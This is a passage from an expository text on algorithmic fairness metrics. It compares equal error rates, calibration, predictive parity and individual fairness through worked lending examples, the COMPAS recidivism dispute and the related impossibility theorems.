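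Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, invents a disease test that shows how much can depend on this. She imagines 100 patients from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Sick people whom the test misses | 6/66 = 9% | 22/38 = 58% |
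| Healthy people who get a false alarm | 20/34 = 59% | 5/62 = 8% |
| Positive results that are correct | 60/80 = 75% | 16/21 = 76% |

This test is much worse for the Blues if the disease is deadly and the treatment harmless, but the Greens have the stronger complaint if the disease is mild and the treatment dangerous. We can't tell from the table which group has the stronger complaint, because it doesn't include what happens to patients afterwards.

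The fairness toolkit Aequitas turns the idea into a rule that compares false positives when a system punishes people and false negatives when it helps them. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, reports two objections. The rule permits any inequality in undeserved benefits, even if dangerous prisoners from one group are mistakenly released far more often than those from another. It also relies on a clear distinction between people whom a mistake makes worse off and people whom it doesn't, but a mistaken release can harm the prisoner's victims. The second problem also arises in lending, because a borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay ends up with fees and a damaged credit record. A lender that looked only at wrongful refusals would overlook that harm, which is a reason to prefer equalised odds to equal opportunity in lending.

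### The argument from burden

The intuitive case for equal error rates can be set out in steps:

1. Wrongly detaining or investigating an innocent person, or refusing a qualified one, harms someone who has done nothing to deserve it.
2. Innocent people in different groups have an equal claim not to suffer this harm.
3. A fair system therefore exposes them to the same risk of it.
4. If false positive rates differ, innocent people in one group face a higher risk.
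5. So a system with unequal false positive rates is unfair to that group.

Hellman quotes a version of the first step from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, who object that innocent members of the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Her own argument is more careful and concerns the balance between the two kinds of error.

Hellman begins by noting that any threshold implies a decision about how bad each kind of mistake is. Airport security accepts many false alarms because missing one attacker could be deadly. Criminal courts instead accept that some guilty people will go free, to avoid convicting innocent ones. She then points out that a court can express this decision either as a required level of confidence, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, or as a target ratio of errors, such as ten guilty people freed for each innocent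 person convicted. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict White defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black ones, everyone would call that racial discrimination. She argues that the ratio is another way of stating the same rule, so applying different ratios to different races is discrimination too.

Hellman's measure, error ratio parity, requires groups to have the same ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate. In the disease example the ratio is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. The measure is weaker than equalised odds. A system whose false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in one group and both 40% in another would pass, because the ratio is 1 in each group. Hellman's wording switches between dividing rates and dividing numbers of people, which can give different results. The loan system's ratio of rates is 1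 in both groups, but it makes 80 false positives and 120 false negatives in A, and 120 and 80 in B, so the ratios of numbers are about 0.67 and 1.5.

### Long's reply

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects the fourth step of the argument from burden. He imagines a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher makes mistakes, but 80% of the Bs she gives in each section are correct.

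| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 2/20 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to suffer this mistake as those in Section 1, and wishes he had been in Section 1. Long thinks Filbert has no reason to wish this, because the teacher would have read his paper the same way there and given it a B, and a B is wrong 20% of the time in either section.

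Long uses this to argue more generally that a higher false positive rate in someone's group gives that person no reason to prefer belonging to another group. Without such a reason, the person has no valid complaint that the difference in rates makes the procedure unfair to them. And if no member of the group has that complaint, the difference isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

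He adds that equalising the rates can require absurd remedies. The teacher would have to raise marks in Section 2, or lower them in Section 1, only because more of Section 2's papers deserved a B. Or suppose a city gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest, and Black residents are rearrested at a higher rate. To equalise false positive rates, the city would have to set a higher risk threshold for Black residents, and would deny some of them money that it gave to White residents at the same risk.

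According to Long, equal error rates look obviously right because people are thinking of a case without uncertainty. Suppose a guide knows that 50 men and 100 women are all short enough for a caving trip, but has to leave 30 of them behind. Everyone should then have the same 20% chance of staying home. A lender or a judge doesn't know who is qualified, so they can't equalize chances in this way.

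The disagreement depends on what one holds fixed when working out Filbert's risk. If one holds fixed the paper he wrote, his section makes no difference. If one holds fixed only that he deserved an A, his risk was 40%, because more of the A papers in Section 2 looked like B papers. This is consistent with Long's numbers, in which an A from this teacher is correct 90% of the time in Section 1 but only 60% in Section 2. A defender of equal error rates can say that qualified people are entitled to be recognised as qualified, and that it matters if the available evidence regularly fails to show that qualified members of one group are qualified. That seems a fair complaint about the evidence, but less clearly one about the teacher.

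### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a related objection that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. They argue that unequal treatment shows up at the margin, the score at which the decision changes. Error rates average over everybody, including people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when the same rule applies to everyone. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

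Suppose a different lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and approves anyone with a chance of at least 80%. Each group again has 1,000 applicants, and the base rates are still 60% and 40%:

| Chance of repaying | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Approve | 500, of whom 450 would repay | 250, of whom 225 would repay |
| 50% | Refuse | 250, of whom 125 would repay | 250, of whom 125 would repay |
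| 10% | Refuse | 250, of whom 25 would repay | 500, of whom 50 would repay |
| **Good borrowers refused** | | 150 of 600 (25%) | 175 of 400 (44%) |
| **Bad risks approved** | | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 25 of 600 (4%) |

The lender makes the same decision for any two applicants with the same chance of repaying. It still refuses 44% of the good borrowers in group B and 25% of those in group A, because fewer of B's applicants are in the top row.

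To satisfy equal opportunity without refusing more people in A, the lender would have to approve 150 of B's 250 applicants in the middle row. Of those, 75 would repay, which lowers B's rate of wrongful refusal to 25%, and 75 would default. The lender would then be applying a different rule to each group. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying would have a 60% chance of a loan in group B and no chance in group A.

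The same thing happens in real records from Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were arrested again for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model to these records and imagined a court that detained everyone with an estimated risk above 25%. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, although the model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, it scored the reoffender higher 76% of the time when both were Black and 75% when both were White.

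They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in the merged set the average score. This lowered the false positive rate, but it matched the White rate only when the scores ranked Black defendants correctly 57% of the time, barely better than chance. By that point, luck rather than risk largely determined which Black defendants were detained. This result counts against Hardt and colleagues' hope that the metric would reward better data, at least where developers equalise only false positive rates.

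False positive rates can also fall without helping anyone. Suppose a court wrongly detains 200 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. If police then arrest 1,000 more Black residents for minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all, the rate drops to 10%. The same 200 people are still in jail, and 1,000 more have been arrested.

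### Replies to the objection

Hellman accepts most of this. An error ratio reflects a group's mix of strong and weak evidence as well as the rule, so she calls a gap "suggestive" of unfairness, not proof of it. But she thinks a large gap creates a duty to spend more on checking the data, since records about groups that have suffered discrimination are especially likely to be wrong, and a duty to avoid what she calls compounding injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may be predicting accurately, but it adds to the harm of a wrong that somebody else did to them. Long also thinks the rate can matter indirectly. When a community loses many harmless people to detention, each further detention may do more damage, which can justify a higher threshold.

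Another reply is that a single threshold is only as fair as the scores behind it. Suppose groups A and B both had the mix of applicants that A has in the table above, but the lender had detailed files on A and knew nothing about B except that 60% of its members repay. Everyone in B would get a score of 60%, so with a threshold of 80% the lender would approve three-quarters of the good borrowers in A and none in B. The rule is the same for everyone and each score is correct on average, but the gap in true positive rates reveals the problem. The false positive rate would be misleading because it is zero in B, the same effect that Corbett-Davies and Goel produced when they blurred their scores. They recognise the danger and want lenders to use the best estimates available, but an auditor who checks only for a common threshold won't find out whether a lender has done so.

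According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Suppose the lender in the infra-marginality table found a way to tell which applicants in the middle row would repay, and approved them. Wrongful refusals would fall from 25% to 4% in A and from 44% to 12.5% in B, with no separate rule for either group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, on well-behaved data and within a margin, a more accurate classifier comes closer to the single-threshold standard. Both camps can therefore support better information as a remedy, where it exists.

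Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, raises the more basic objection that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from profit maximisation, and so reflect the decision-maker's interests rather than those of disadvantaged groups. This is a reasonable worry about lending, where the bank picks the threshold, but it applies less to the Broward example, where the threshold is meant to weigh the harm of detention against the harm of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that different thresholds may be right where the same mistake does more harm in one group than in another.

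In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. When models trained separately on two racial groups did equally well, participants preferred a joint system that was equally accurate for both groups. But when one group's model did worse, they often thought it fairer for the joint system to keep that difference. The researchers asked about overall accuracy, not false positives, and recruited participants through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. People who have been wrongly refused or detained might answer differently.

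On balance, the objectors are right that a gap in error rates doesn't prove that a system applies different rules to different groups, and that forcing the gap to zero can introduce different rules. They have not shown that the gap is unimportant. Auditors can use the error rates to see how often a system fails qualified or innocent people in each group, but someone then has to find out whether different risks, poor data or different rules caused the gap.

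### What error rates add, and what they depend on

Comparing error rates reveals careless selection even when selection rates are equal. The lender that approved 500 people carefully in group A and 500 at random in group B approved 75% of the good borrowers in A but only 50% of those in B. It also approved 12.5% of the bad risks in A and 50% of those in B, so it fails both conditions of equalised odds by a wide margin.

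However, the metric depends on the outcome label, which Hardt and colleagues assume is correct. Errors in the label can hide a gap completely. Suppose that in the original loan system, the records class 600 people in group B as bad risks, but 100 of them would really repay. Suppose also that the lender approves 20 of those 100, the same share as for the rest of the 600. Group B then has 500 good borrowers, of whom the lender approves 340, or 68%. An auditor working from the records would still report that the lender approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups.

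Even a perfectly accurate label doesn't show why an outcome occurred. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalised odds is liable to miss unfairness where a protected characteristic has itself affected people's qualifications. For example, employers might pay members of group B less because of their race, and some of those members might default on loans because of the lower pay.

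## Equal reliability of scores, and why it conflicts with equal error rates

An auditor who compares error rates starts from what people did and checks how the system treated them. A loan officer instead has an applicant's score and wants to know how likely that person is to repay. Predictive parity and calibration within groups both test whether she can rely on the system equally for every group.

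### Decisions and scores

Predictive parity applies to decisions. As an equation, it requires:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

Statisticians call each side of this equation the positive predictive value (PPV). The loan system's PPV is 86% in group A and 73% in group B.

Calibration within groups applies to scores, before anyone sets a threshold. For every score *s*, it requires:

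P(would repay | score *s*, A) = P(would repay | score *s*, B) = *s*

Of the applicants who score 0.7, for example, 70% should repay in each group. Some researchers drop the final "= *s*" and require only that the groups have the same repayment rate at each score. This makes little practical difference, since a developer can then relabel the scores to equal the true repayment rates.

Calibrated scores can still fail predictive parity. Garg and colleagues give an example with 100 applicants in each group, shown here with relabelled scores:

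| Score | Orange group | Blue group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40, of whom 30 would repay | 20, of whom 15 would repay | Approve |
| 0.5 | 20, of whom 10 would repay | 40, of whom 20 would repay | Approve |
| 0.4 | 40, of whom 16 would repay | 40, of whom 16 would repay | Refuse |
| **Approved applicants who repay** | 40/60 = 67% | 35/60 = 58% | |

Every score is accurate in both groups, but more of the approved blue applicants are near the threshold, which lowers their average.

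Decisions can also satisfy predictive parity when the scores behind them are not calibrated. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 0.7 or 0.9, and in each group equal numbers of people get each score. In group A the scores are accurate. In group B they are reversed, so 70% of those who score 0.9 repay and 90% of those who score 0.7 do. The lender satisfies predictive parity because 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups. But if it charges higher interest to people with lower scores, the borrowers in B who are most likely to repay will pay the higher rate.

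### The case for equal reliability

The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that if people with the same score have different chances of the outcome depending on their group, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat them differently by group.

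Suppose a lender's scores are accurate for group A but understate the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points for everyone in group B. If the lender ignores this error and approves anyone who scores at least 80%, a member of A needs an 80% chance of repaying and a member of B needs a 90% chance. The lender holds B to a higher standard, although its written rule is the same for everyone.

Calibration also avoids the problem of infra-marginality. It compares people with the same score, so it doesn't depend on how many strong or weak applicants each group has, unlike predictive parity, which averages over everyone above the threshold.

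Predictive parity has a practical advantage in lending. As Garg and colleagues note, a lender can calculate the PPV from the loans it makes, whereas the true positive rate also depends on whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender can likewise check calibration only at scores where it approves loans.

Calibration often requires no special effort because ordinary training tends to produce it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove this for many settings in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*. They also prove that the closer a score comes to the best possible predictor, the more it violates equalised odds and equal selection rates. A developer who chooses calibration as the fairness metric may therefore be approving the model that ordinary training would have produced anyway.

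### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the best-known defence of calibration, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that none of eleven statistical criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. He describes an algorithm that is obviously fair and shows that it violates the other ten.

In his example, each person has a coin and belongs to one of two rooms, which stand for social groups. A label on each coin gives its chance of landing heads. The algorithm reads the label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The numbers below are illustrative:

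| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 60 labelled 0.8, 40 labelled 0.05 | 50 labelled 0.6, 50 labelled 0.4 |
| Expected heads | 48 + 2 = 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| People predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 12/50 = 24% | 20/50 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 2/50 = 4% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Predicted heads that are correct | 48/60 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |

The algorithm fails equal selection rates, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the two rooms have the same base rate. It satisfies only calibration, since the share of coins that land heads matches the label in each room (80% of those labelled 0.8, for example). Yet nobody in Room 2 can complain of unfair treatment, because the algorithm ignored the rooms and no other method could have predicted the tosses better.

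Hedden accepts that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness, and denies only that it amounts to unfairness or guarantees it. His argument is about predictions, and he says that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

### Replies to Hedden

*People are not coins* (2022) replies that the coin case doesn't carry over to most automated decisions about people, because a coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a lender's score comes from data about how similar people behaved. A co-author's summary, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds that some of the rejected criteria might be necessary for fairness in some of the most widely used systems.

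This reply seems right about lending. The coin's label in Hedden's example contains everything anyone could know about the toss, whereas a lender's files contain only what someone chose to collect, which may be much less for one group. The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness when predictions are as good as possible, but it leaves open whether a real lender's predictions are that good.

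Other critics argue that calibration isn't necessary for fairness either. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias, and that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, equate fairness with non-discrimination and conclude that miscalibration is unfair only in some cases.

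In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) disputes the claim that a calibrated score has the "same meaning" across groups. She points out that everybody belongs to many groups. Suppose 70% of applicants who score 0.7 repay, whether they are Black or White, but the figure is 80% for homeowners and 60% for renters. The score is accurate for Black applicants as a group but too high for renters, and it isn't clear which fact should guide a lender assessing a Black renter. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race is no reason to think that race is the right class for judging what this person's score means.

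A developer can't calibrate scores for every possible group unless the predictor is perfect. For any other predictor, Hu notes, one can define a group consisting of the people it gets wrong. Nobody would ask for calibration within that group, so a developer could reasonably test only legally protected characteristics and combinations of them. Those tests would still detect scores that systematically overstate or understate the risk for, say, Black women. But the developer could then no longer claim that a decision-maker should base their beliefs about each individual on a calibrated score.

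### Scoring by neighbourhood

Even if calibration is necessary for fairness, it isn't sufficient. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a lender that wants to discriminate by race without using race. If Black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods with higher default rates, the lender can score everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignore individual information such as income.

Suppose 70% of applicants from the north of a city repay and 30% of those from the south do, whatever their group. Each group has 1,000 applicants, but 800 members of A live in the north and 800 members of B live in the south. In both areas, 90% of people with a steady income repay and 10% of the rest do. The two scoring methods below use the same approval threshold of 50%:

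| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers | 620 | 380 |
| **Scores based on neighbourhood** | | |
| Approved | 800, of whom 560 repay (70%) | 200, of whom 140 repay (70%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 60 (10%) | 240 (63%) |
| **Scores based on income** | | |
| Approved | 650, of whom 585 repay (90%) | 350, of whom 315 repay (90%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 35 (6%) | 65 (17%) |

Both methods are calibrated within groups and satisfy predictive parity. But a lender using the neighbourhood scores rejects 200 people in group B who live in the south and have a steady income, 180 of whom would repay. An auditor who checked only calibration and predictive parity would find nothing wrong, whereas the gap in true positive rates would be a strong reason to investigate.

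A lender could use even cruder scores by giving each applicant their group's base rate, 62% for A and 38% for B. Those scores would also be calibrated, but with a threshold of 50%, the lender would approve everyone in A and nobody in B.

Calibration tests whether scores are right on average, but not whether the lender used the information it had. In a talk abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel calls calibration "generally desirable" but says it "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". To find discrimination that comes from omitted information, an auditor has to know what the lender left out and test whether adding it would improve the predictions.

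### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between equal reliability and equal error rates became famous through COMPAS, a score US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. Their article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

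COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or above as a prediction of reoffending. The table below shows their error rates and the base rates that Chouldechova (2017) calculated from the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The last two rows are calculated from these figures.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
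| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a lower-risk score (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Share of lower-risk defendants who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk score. After adjusting for criminal history, reoffending, age and gender, the reporters found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score.

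Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. A higher-risk score was about as reliable for Black defendants as for White ones, since 63% of the Black defendants who received one reoffended, as did 59% of the White defendants. Other researchers defended COMPAS by showing that it was calibrated. Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates even at a cut-off of 7, which some critics preferred because they thought ProPublica's was too low.

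Both sides calculated correctly but disagreed about which comparison shows bias. Both also used re-arrest to measure reoffending, although it is a doubtful measure.

Chouldechova calculates how the gap in false positive rates could affect defendants. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone with a higher-risk score. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would then serve about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants, since (0.449 − 0.235) × 12 ≈ 2.6. Predictive parity does not prevent this. If a higher-risk score instead brought help, such as drug treatment, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

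### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova also shows that Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides with an imperfect score. The short proof starts with the number of true positives in a group, which is TPR × *pN*, where TPR is the true positive rate, *p* is the group's base rate and *N* is its size.

PPV is the share of selected people who have the outcome, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the outcome:

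FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different *p*, their FPRs must differ unless PPV is 100%, in which case both FPRs are zero.

In the loan example, suppose the lender wants group B to have the same PPV as group A, 480/560, while both true positive rates stay at 80%. The middle term is then 1/6 for both groups:

- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 20%
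- Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 8.9%

The lender would have to cut the number of bad risks it approves in B from 120 of 600 to about 53, and still approve 320 of the 400 good borrowers. It can't do this by raising the threshold for B, since that would also turn away good borrowers. It would need better information about B than it has about A, or it would have to make its predictions about A worse.

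The identity also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates comes from base rates. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the White rate, but the actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS also identified a larger share of Black reoffenders than White ones (72% against 52%), which widened the gap, while the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it. The different base rates made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable, but its size also depended on these other two differences.

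Predictive parity is easier to combine with other metrics if the developer gives up part of equalised odds. Garg and colleagues show that it is compatible with equal opportunity, but the false positive rates then differ between groups, as with the 20% and 8.9% above. It is also compatible with equal selection rates, but the true positive rates must then be inversely proportional to the base rates. If the lender approved 80% of good borrowers in B, it could approve only 53% of those in A.

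### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result is about yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar one for scores, using three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

Under the theorem, no scoring method can meet all three conditions unless prediction is perfect, meaning the data settle for certain who has the outcome, or the groups have equal base rates. This applies to scores from human judges as well as software, whether or not they use group membership.

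The proof uses only averages. Let *y* be the average score of people who would repay and *x* the average score of those who would not. By the second and third conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Calibration means that a group's average score must equal its base rate, so

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

With the base rates from the loan example, *x* has to be 1.5 × (1 − *y*) for group A and 0.67 × (1 − *y*) for group B. Both equations can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means every good borrower scores 1 and every bad risk scores 0.

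Equal base rates make the three conditions possible but don't guarantee them. With equal base rates, a lender could meet all three by giving everybody the same score, but that score would be useless for choosing borrowers. Hedden's rooms have equal base rates and accurate scores, yet the average scores differ between the rooms.

### How much the theorems rule out

Calibration and equalised odds are not necessarily incompatible if one applies to the scores and the other to the decisions, as the blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out. People often omit this exception when they summarise these results.

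The loan system shows this. Suppose it gives approved applicants a score of 0.86 in A and 0.73 in B, and refused applicants 0.27 in A and 0.14 in B. Each score equals the share of applicants with that score who repay, so the scores are calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone produces the original decisions, which satisfy equalised odds. But the lender cannot have predictive parity (86% of approved applicants repay in A, against 73% in B) or equal average scores for good borrowers, who average 0.74 in A and 0.61 in B.

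The theorems are also about exact equality, which few developers would insist on. Small gaps may be good enough, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal.

Rearranging the averages in their proof shows how close. For calibrated scores, let *d* be the difference between the average scores of good and bad borrowers in group B. Then

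(*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ) × (1 − *d*) = *p*ᴬ × (gap for good borrowers) + (1 − *p*ᴬ) × (gap for bad risks)

where each gap is the average score in A minus the average score in B. In the loan example *d* is 0.35, so the left side is 0.2 × 0.65, and the two gaps must average 13 percentage points. If the base rates were 52% and 48% and *d* stayed the same, the gaps would average less than 3 points. Many developers would accept that.

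In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied this question for decisions, allowing groups to differ by up to 5 points in false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV. They found many arithmetically possible combinations of these rates when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20.

The loan example has a base-rate gap of 20 points, and it allows such a combination:

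| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500, of whom 450 repay | 376, of whom 320 repay | |
| True positive rate | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 9.3% | 3.2 points |
| PPV | 90% | 85.1% | 4.9 points |

But this lender is much better than the original one at telling good borrowers from bad in group B. It approves the same number of good borrowers and fewer than half as many bad ones. Its impact ratio is also slightly lower, at 0.75.

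Bell and colleagues then examined five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and US census data. They paired outcomes with characteristics such as sex or race, and for each of the 32 pairings they checked whether any selection of people would keep all three gaps within 5 points. In 29 of them, at least one did.

The result is less encouraging than it sounds because the researchers chose these sets already knowing the outcomes. They showed that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model could find it using only the information available beforehand. They leave the search for such models to later work.

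Some of the successes also come from selecting very few people. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the outcome, yet all three gaps could stay within 5 points if the system selected 5% to 10% of patients. When it selects 5%, the true positive rate averages about 6%, so a 5-point gap would be nearly as large as the rate. A system would pass even if it found 8% of the sick people in one group and half that share in the other.

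### The price of a small gap

More recent work calculates the best trade-offs available. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive a lower limit on unfairness that applies to selection rates and error rates, though not to calibration. For a yes-or-no decision, it is roughly this:

selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

The "larger error-rate gap" is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). TPR − FPR measures how well the system separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. For the loan system, this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both groups, so the selection-rate gap and the larger error-rate gap must add up to at least 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. The system is at that minimum, with a 12-point gap in selection rates and no gap in error rates.

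The rival system from the first section, which approved 500 people in each group, also reaches its minimum total, with no gap in selection rates and 12.5-point gaps in both error rates. Neither developer could reduce the total without making the predictions less informative, so their choice of metric determines where the gap appears.

The same paper proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair, because when groups' data differ, a system can pass every test on the list and still fail another. The proof doesn't show that every system is unfair, because it counts any difference between the groups' data, including differences that a lender may have good reason to act on.

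Another possibility is to change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider systems that change people's behaviour, such as tax audits that encourage honest returns. In their design, an institution first equalises the error rates, randomising some decisions if necessary. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine, until the groups comply at the same rate. The base rates are then equal, so equalised odds and predictive parity can both hold.

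However, two people who receive the same decision may face different penalties because of their group. Penn and Patty find that equal stakes are sometimes possible too, but not always. A lender that charged one racial group more interest to close a gap in a metric would be openly discriminating.

Requiring decisions to satisfy predictive parity can also have perverse results. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, examine which decision rules give the best combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker. These rules always apply thresholds, which may differ between groups, to each person's probability of success. For some metrics, including predictive parity, the best rule can include an upper threshold, so the decision-maker rejects the people most likely to succeed.

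Suppose half of group A's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 70% chance, while the best applicants in group B have a 70% chance. A lender that breaks even at 60% would like to approve all of these people. But 80% of its borrowers in A would then repay, against 70% in B, which violates predictive parity. The lender can't lower A's rate by approving weaker applicants, because A has none. If group B is large enough to be worth serving, the most profitable way to comply is to refuse everyone in A with a 90% chance and lend to those in both groups with a 70% chance. Then 70% of borrowers in each group would repay, but nobody in group B would be better off.

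## Comparisons between similar individuals

The metrics described so far compare groups, so a lender can satisfy them and still treat very similar people differently. The lender at the end of the last section even refused applicants with a 90% chance of repaying while approving others with a 70% chance. Other metrics compare individuals. Some measure whether similar people get similar decisions, and others measure whether a person would have got the same decision if they had belonged to another group.

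### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle of treating like people alike into a formula. Someone first defines a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two applicants, which states how different they are for the task at hand. The system then gives each applicant a probability of each decision. Individual fairness requires that, for every pair of applicants,

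D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here M(*x*) stands for the probabilities the system gives to applicant *x*, and D measures how far apart two applicants' probabilities are. For a yes-or-no loan decision, D can be the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

An ordinary threshold breaks the rule that two applicants' chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between them. Suppose that distance is five times the difference in their chances of repaying, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with chances of 79% and 81% are then 0.1 apart, but a lender with a threshold of 80% always refuses the first and approves the second. To comply, the lender could raise the chance of approval gradually, from zero for applicants with a 70% chance of repaying to certainty for those with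 90%. The two applicants would then have a 45% and a 55% chance of a loan. Some decisions would depend on luck, however, and the weaker applicant would sometimes get a loan when the stronger one didn't.

The rule forbids careless selection from one group, because equally strong applicants in the two groups would then have different chances. But a lender that decided every application by coin toss would satisfy the rule. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the system with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it, which standard optimisation methods can find efficiently.

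Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees equal selection rates only if the two groups as a whole are close together under the chosen distance. If the distance reflects applicants' chance of repaying a loan and the groups repay at different rates, their approval rates can still differ.

### Choosing the measure of likeness

Whoever defines the distance must decide whether two people are alike. This is the hardest question, and the formula doesn't determine the answer. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts, but one has a ten-year credit history and the other a two-year history. Whether they are alike depends on whether a short history is a fair reason to refuse someone. The same question arose in choosing strata.

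Dwork and colleagues call justifying the measure of similarity one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They note that lenders already use credit scores as such a measure. But a lender that relied on these scores would also adopt any discrimination in them. Dwork and colleagues say machine learning can help to compare people within a group, but comparing people across groups may require human judgement. Discrimination is most likely to distort comparisons across groups.

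*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) attributes to Ilvento the proposal that a human arbiter judge how similar people are. Even with an agreed measure of similarity, a developer who sees only a sample of people can't guarantee that every similar pair in the population is treated similarly. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) therefore proposes a weaker version of this condition.

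### Counterfactual fairness

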